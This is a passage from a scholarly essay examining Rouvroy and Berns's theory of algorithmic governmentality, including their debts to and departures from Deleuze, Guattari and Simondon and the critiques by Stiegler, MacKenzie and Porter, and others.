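Rouvroy and Berns qualify the thesis themselves. They see a growing scarcity (*raréfaction*) of occasions for becoming a subject, but they reject the idea that digital technology simply dissolves the individual, which some writers call "desubjectivation". They also reject the idea that personalised services put the individual at the centre of everything. Social networks, they say, produce "hyper-subjects" for whom building an identity has become a reason to live, and an environment that takes over trivial choices might even free people's minds for better things. The claim of scarcity is more moderate than the claim of dissolution and easier to test, because researchers could in principle count whether institutions hold fewer interviews, hearings and appeals.

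In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy describes the autonomous individual of liberal theory as a useful and perhaps necessary fiction that never matched any real person, and she doesn't mourn it. The law has to presuppose someone who can answer for his acts, and a trial gives people the opportunity to become that person. *La vie n'est pas donnée* (Rouvroy, 2017) adds that people can become answerable after the act, however little freedom they had when they acted.

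Rouvroy thinks it is not enough for people to speak separately. The 2017 article criticises Emmanuel Macron's French presidential campaign, which used algorithms to analyse 25,000 individual answers to a door-to-door questionnaire. She objects that the analysis was supposed to produce a political programme directly, without public debate of the answers.

In the 2016 article on capitalism and neoliberalism, Rouvroy concludes that algorithmic governmentality is "without subjects", but concedes that it gives the individuals it ranks a peculiar kind of subjectivity. The two claims are compatible in her narrow sense of "subject", because these individuals no longer have to account for themselves. In Foucault's broader sense, though, people whom lenders and employers rank are subjects, since they are under someone else's power, and some of them will come to see themselves as they are ranked. Rouvroy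 is therefore closer than "without subjects" suggests to Gamez, who also finds a new mode of subjectivity under digital conditions.

Berns also gives evidence that institutions still demand that people and organizations account for themselves. In *Rendre la révolte impossible* he names the report as one of the main instruments of contemporary government. Individuals, companies and research centres have to describe their own activities, and others then evaluate and rank them. He sees this as a new use of the model of confession. An employer can make staff write self-assessments and also profile them without their knowledge, so it may require a person's account of herself for one purpose and not need it for another.

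The Quantified Self movement, whose members track their own bodies and habits, is another difficult case. Rouvroy and Berns concede in a note that self-tracking resembles confession, but argue that it presupposes someone who already wants to improve and knows the norm, whereas most people have no relationship with their statistical double. Reigeluth (2014) gives the practice more weight. He studies it alongside predictive policing and argues that self-control and control of the self are interdependent parts of algorithmic governmentality. A runner who checks her heart rate against a target applies a norm to herself, and she may also produce data that an insurer could use to profile her. If Reigeluth is right, some profiling depends on people who have internalized a norm.

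Many profiling systems therefore need no subject, because a lender or an airline can act on a profile without hearing from the person. But "without subject" doesn't describe everyone who lives with such systems.

Weiskopf and Hansen (2023), in *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Space of Ethics*, reach a similar view about the workplace. They examine "people analytics", the use of data and algorithms to manage staff, with facial recognition and drones as examples. They argue that automated decisions and secret criteria restrict people's ability to reflect and take responsibility, but that employees and others can also expose and contest the values and interests in a system. They conclude that the space for ethical conduct changes shape rather than disappearing, and call for empirical studies of how it closes and opens.

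Warnsholdt takes up the fear in Rouvroy's title that critique may end. She reads Rouvroy as defending a legal subject who trusts that the outcome of a trial is undecided when it begins. Someone a system has classed as dangerous can't disprove the accusation, because it concerns what he might do, so he never quite counts as a non-offender. Warnsholdt shares the worry but objects that critique is older than the Enlightenment and has been tied to other ideas of the subject before. She leaves open which ideas might serve now.

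She also notes that Zuboff gives critics an opponent, the five largest technology companies, whereas Rouvroy's theory leaves no "them" to confront. Berns admits that he passed too quickly over the commercial and political interests behind the norms because he wanted to emphasize how harmless the norms appear. If the analysis includes those interests, people who never have to account for themselves could still demand an account from the companies and agencies that profile them.

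## What does Rouvroy take from Deleuze, and where does she turn against him?

The 2010 article *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique* has a section titled "The 'dividualisation' of the subjects of algorithmic governmentality", where Rouvroy and Berns apply Deleuze's word "dividual" to the scattered digital traces that profiling puts together. They are less happy with "control", the other key word of his *Postscript*. They use it in the article's subtitle but correct it on the second page to an anticipation "of a new kind".

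The article cites the *Postscript* in two footnotes, both to the page of the French edition that contains the passage on a medicine "without doctor or patient". Rouvroy and Berns do not list the essay in the bibliography of their 2013 article. They rely on *Difference and Repetition*, on Deleuze's review of a book by the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, and on *Anti-Oedipus* and *A Thousand Plateaus*, which he wrote with Guattari. They also list a 1987 lecture and a 1990 interview in which Deleuze talks about control, but cite them for a different idea. Rouvroy's 2016 article on capitalism cites *Anti-Oedipus* and *The Fold*.

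Rouvroy therefore takes little more than a word and an example from the *Postscript*. Turning to Deleuze's other books is reasonable because, as *Control Societies* points out, the essay is too short to explain control fully and relies on concepts from his other writings.

### Control and anticipation

MacKenzie and Porter, in *Totalizing Institutions, Critique and Resistance*, define Deleuze's dividual as a bundle of elements that vary together without referring to a single subject. Rouvroy and Berns say much the same in their 2010 article, but add that the dividual has no inner life. Yet when Deleuze discusses salaries, he says that bonuses and contests divide each worker inwardly, which the worker presumably feels. Shackell, an information systems researcher, reads the dividual as someone who has internalised this treatment and thinks of himself as a net worth or a mortgage. For Rouvroy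 and Berns, there is nobody at the level of the dividual who could internalise anything. Rouvroy came closer to Shackell's reading in her 2014 seminar talk, when she worried that people were coming to see themselves as merely quantified.

Deleuze's idea of modulation, a mould that keeps changing its shape, also has a counterpart in Rouvroy's work with Berns. According to them, everything people do, regular or irregular, is recorded and shifts the statistical norm. They don't call this modulation, and use the verb "modulate" for the law's varying of the likelihood or severity of a penalty.

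Deleuze called marketing the instrument of social control, and Rouvroy and Berns give it a similar role. They hardly discuss debt, except to treat a loan application as an occasion for profiling. Deleuze's "man in debt" has to know that he owes money and keep promising to repay it, which makes him a poor example of someone governed without being a subject.

The largest difference concerns space and time. Deleuze contrasts closed spaces with open ones. His example in the 1987 lecture, quoted in *Periodizing With Control*, is the highway, where people can drive anywhere without confinement and still be "perfectly controlled". Rouvroy and Berns instead contrast constraining bodies with structuring what bodies may do later, and they describe this as a shift from a "topological axis" to a "temporal axis".

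The two accounts can be combined. Deleuze doesn't explain how the computer in Guattari's imagined city determines whose card will open a barrier. Rouvroy and Berns list permission to enter certain places among the uses of profiling, so a profile could determine in advance whose card will fail.

Rouvroy pays less attention to institutions than Deleuze does. MacKenzie and Porter observe that the *Postscript* opens with the crisis of schools, factories and hospitals and gradually turns to machines, and they count Rouvroy among the readers who focus on technology. In their view, institutions have changed without disappearing, and now treat people as permanently unfinished, with messages such as "you are still a learner, you know". Rouvroy's emphasis on how power avoids addressing people makes it hard to see the kind of power that constantly addresses an employee who has to keep attending training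 courses.

### The virtual

Rouvroy draws more on Deleuze's concept of the virtual than on his account of control. Deleuze contrasts the virtual with the actual and treats both as real, whereas in everyday speech "virtual" refers to whatever happens on a screen. Rouvroy explicitly adopts Deleuze's distinction in 2014. She says people are always more than what they currently are, because their past, dreams and plans also belong to them. She compares the role of this virtual dimension to that of utopias in a community, and she thinks it allows people to call themselves free even if the world is deterministic.

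Rouvroy's example of power acting on the virtual is software Amazon patented to send out orders before customers have finalised them. Suppose a customer has looked at the same novel several times this week. She might buy it, borrow it from a friend or decide against it. If Amazon sends it before she decides, the company has turned one of her tendencies into a fact, which Rouvroy calls the actualisation of the virtual. Rouvroy thinks the virtual is a target because unused capacities make people unpredictable, and unpredictable people interrupt the flow of goods, money and data.

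In 2010 Rouvroy and Berns said that statistical government aims to "eradicate the virtual". By 2014 Rouvroy said only that it neutralises the virtual's effects, and she listed things that escape recording, such as past projects that nobody carried out. The later version is more plausible, since the customer can still send the novel back.

Rouvroy's concept of the virtual is only partly Deleuze's. In *Difference and Repetition*, he warned against confusing the virtual with the possible. People can picture a possible event in advance, as a copy of reality that lacks only existence, but nobody can foresee the form the virtual will take. The 2010 article runs "the possible, the probable, the virtual" together. On potentiality, it cites the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who emphasises the capacity not to do what one can do. Rouvroy's favourite cases, such as the person who could commit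 an offence and doesn't, are closer to Agamben than to Deleuze.

By 2013 Rouvroy and Berns had recovered Deleuze's distinction. They quote a commentary on Simondon according to which "the possible does not already contain the actual", and they describe algorithms as offering people a possible future that they only have to slip into. This makes the argument about pre-emption more exact. A profile projects future acts from past ones, so a company that arranges people's surroundings to fit the profile leaves less room for acts nobody has imagined.

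The distinction gives them another reason to find data protection law inadequate, because profiling is about what people might become. In 2010 they proposed three "metarights" that would each give people room to depart from their records: the rights to forget and be forgotten, to disobey, and to account for one's own acts.

### Signals without meaning

Rouvroy takes the idea of machinic enslavement from Guattari. In a 1980 seminar that Rouvroy and Berns quote, Guattari describes someone daydreaming while driving. The driver's reflexes deal with the road while he thinks about something else, or almost sleeps, until a signal wakes him. Meanwhile he functions as part of the car without anyone having to tell him who he is.

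Social subjection works by assigning roles. Rouvroy quotes a 1977 passage in which Guattari lists roles such as doctor, child, teacher, man and woman. People recognise themselves in these roles through language, but the columns of figures on a stock exchange have their effects without anyone recognising himself in them.

The Italian philosopher Maurizio Lazzarato connected the two forms of power with two kinds of sign. One form subjects people through words and other meaningful signs, by addressing them and making them speak. The other works through "a-signifying" signs, which act directly on nerves, memory and attention, so that people function as inputs and outputs of a machine. Rouvroy and Berns count raw data among the a-signifying signs.

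They apply the idea to the flight to Pisa, but it fits badly there because a price is a meaningful sign to the customer. A better example in the 2010 article comes from the philosopher Brian Massumi's work on American terror alerts. These alerts are vague about the source, nature and place of the threat, and because they have so little content, they act on what Massumi calls the "irritability" of bodies.

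MacKenzie and Porter doubt that algorithms can do entirely without meaning. They argue that an algorithm works only if its signs have a fixed significance. A shop's software might count a click as a sign of interest, though people click for many reasons. If MacKenzie and Porter are right, designers give the data their meaning, and people can dispute it even if they are never asked to explain themselves.

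Deleuze and Guattari thought that subjection persisted alongside enslavement. Their example in *A Thousand Plateaus* is television, which subjects viewers by addressing them as an audience and enslaves them as components of the circuit through which its images pass. Rouvroy and Berns allow for this combination when they attribute the "hyper-subjects" of social networks to the meaningful signs that circulate there. This is a good reason to read "without subject" as describing one side of algorithmic power.

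### The turn against the rhizome

A rhizome is an underground stem, like ginger, that can send up shoots at many points. Deleuze and Guattari made it their image of a network without centre or hierarchy, unlike a tree, whose branches all grow from one trunk. In 2010 Rouvroy and Berns described profiling data as "rhizomatic" in passing, and three years later they made the comparison central. Data mining links heterogeneous data without starting from established categories, does not privilege an average man, and keeps revising its profiles as new links appear. They write that people now face the "material" actualisation of the rhizome, and ask whether it helps anyone to become free.

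Rouvroy and Berns first question relations that involve nobody else. Profiling turns a person into many profiles, but all of them refer back to her. In 2014 Rouvroy gave the example of an online bookshop that recommends a title because customers with similar purchases also bought it. The reader may feel part of a community, but she cannot meet its other members. Rouvroy and Berns borrow Deleuze's phrase the "missing people", for a people that does not exist yet, and suggest that a relation must involve at least such a people.

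Rouvroy and Berns also ask what freedom a network can offer when it presents people with desires they haven't yet formed. A personalised offer, for example, reaches a customer before she has expressed any wish for the product. The remaining question is what a relation can lead to if the system excludes anything unforeseen. Rouvroy and Berns accept that clearing away old hierarchies is a kind of liberation, but they don't consider it freedom in the strong sense, because it serves no project and helps nobody to become anything.

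These questions draw on Simondon (1924–1989), from whom Deleuze also took the contrast between mould and modulation. *Simondon and the technologies of control* explains that, for Simondon, individuals are only temporary effects of more fundamental processes of becoming, whereas philosophers have often started with finished individuals and asked how they relate. Such a process needs a "metastable" state, which a small change can upset. It also needs "disparation", a tension between unlike orders that do not yet communicate.

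The usual example is eyesight. Each eye receives a slightly different image, and the two cannot be laid exactly over each other. The brain resolves this difference by perceiving depth, which neither image contains. Rouvroy and Berns use "disparateness" for the difference that must exist before such a resolution can happen.

Rouvroy and Berns argue that data mining turns each relation into a finished thing, a measurement that a computer stores and correlates with other measurements. They therefore deny that it puts Simondon's ideas into practice, even though it works on relations and can ignore the individuals they connect. If someone departs from a profile, the departure becomes new data that refines the profile, so no tension remains from which something new could form. Rouvroy (2014), in *Algorithmic Governmentality and the End(s) of Critique*, therefore objects that personalization continuously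 stifles the differences of scale on which becoming depends.

Rouvroy and Berns stress how heterogeneous the data are, so it may be unclear why data mining does not supply plenty of disparateness. They could answer that a purchase and a journey are no longer disparate in Simondon's sense once a computer has coded both in the same form. That answer is convincing about the database but less so about the people outside it, who can still dispute how a system has classified them.

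Rouvroy and Berns want to protect such disagreement. They call the place where people address one another across their differences "the common", and Rouvroy looks to courts, theatres and laboratories to provide it. MacKenzie and Porter find this hope compelling, but they consider it a disputable political position that cannot ground a critique of control.

### Deleuze against Deleuze

In their notes, Rouvroy and Berns say that they are criticising neither Simondon nor the rhizome, and that algorithmic governmentality only appears to embody the rhizome. They explain that Deleuze and Guattari offered the rhizome more as a strategy against an oppressive hierarchy than as a description. But the main text says that the metaphor now seems to have become properly descriptive. This is hard to reconcile with the notes, because a merely apparent rhizome doesn't show what a real one would do.

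The likeness is also weaker than they suggest. In a passage they quote, Deleuze and Guattari describe the rhizome as an "antimemory" with no organising memory. Algorithmic government, according to the 2010 article, depends on a "total digital memory", and the companies and agencies that own the databases are the network's centres.

Deleuze and Guattari also did not think that rhizomes were harmless. They write in the same passage that a rhizome proceeds by "conquest" and "capture", among other things. *A Thousand Plateaus* also warns readers never to believe that a "smooth space", an open space without fixed divisions, will be enough to save them. The criticism therefore applies to readers who mistake the absence of hierarchy for freedom, but mostly not to Deleuze and Guattari.

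In 2014 Rouvroy made a stronger case, arguing that the rhizome had been a response to visible, hierarchical authority, and that "governance" had since replaced government with figures that nobody seems to have decided on. A strategy can stop being useful in this way without having been wrong. She thought the critique of the 1960s still helped to diagnose the situation, but perhaps not to find a way out.

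In the same discussion, Stiegler had called the *Postscript* "a calling into question of Deleuze by Deleuze", though not a disavowal. This reading is persuasive, because Deleuze and Guattari had used flows and continuous variation to describe escapes from a fixed order, and in 1990 Deleuze used similar terms to describe control. Rouvroy and Berns were therefore repeating in 2013 a doubt that Deleuze had already raised in the *Postscript*, which they no longer cited.

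Stiegler disagreed with Rouvroy mainly about whether algorithmic governmentality can last. He called it "entropic", meaning that it destroys the differences it depends on. For example, Google makes money from language, but Stiegler thought that its model reduces the diversity of languages and would eventually leave nothing to exploit. He also cited Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, who admitted after the 2008 crash that financial models had relied on only about twenty years of data. Stiegler said that finance had, in Kant's terms, automated the understanding, which analyses, and lost reason, which decides.

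The 2008 crash is hard to reconcile with Rouvroy and Berns's claim that failures cannot throw algorithmic government into crisis because it absorbs them as data. A bookshop can learn from a customer who ignores its recommendation, but the banks could not wait for their models to improve. Stiegler's forecasts were less sound. He expected Amazon to replace its entire workforce with robots, but the company went on hiring for years.

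*Bernard Stiegler on Algorithmic Governmentality* describes Stiegler's use of the concept as both an adoption and a critical re-reading. In *Automatic Society* (2015), he argued that people should use the time automation frees to "de-automatise", or interpret and decide where machines only calculate. This was also his answer to Rouvroy's list of things that escape digitisation. He thought everything could be digitised but not everything could be reduced to calculation, so he wanted to build digital tools for interpretation. Rouvroy placed more hope in the body, whose illnesses and suffering are hard to predict and make people respond to one another.

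Other philosophers have used Rouvroy's work to continue Deleuze's. In *Pensare l'impersonale tra vitalismo e macchinismo*, Tosel (2016) uses algorithmic governmentality to argue that society has become the system of control that the *Postscript* described. She connects that essay with *Immanence: A Life*, a late text about impersonal life. She so keeps the word "control", which Rouvroy and Berns had corrected.

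In a 2017 article, Paolo Vignola, who translated Rouvroy's 2016 article into Italian, cites the argument about Simondon and the rhizome alongside work on collective individuation by Harry Halpin and Yuk Hui. Halpin and Hui proposed social networks built around groups with shared projects instead of individual profiles. That would be a practical answer to the complaint that every profile leads back to one isolated person.

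Mercedes Bunz turns to Deleuze for a different way of criticising digital technology. In the summary of her chapter, she names Foucault, Deleuze and the computer scientist Philip Agre but not Rouvroy, although she starts from a similar problem. She argues that digital calculation obscures the power exercised on individuals, so power no longer guarantees that they can resist. She takes from Agre a "critical technical practice" that develops from a situation instead of a subject. If this practice is workable, critics could challenge a profiling system through its technical faults and assumptions, even if the people it profiles have had no chance to speak.
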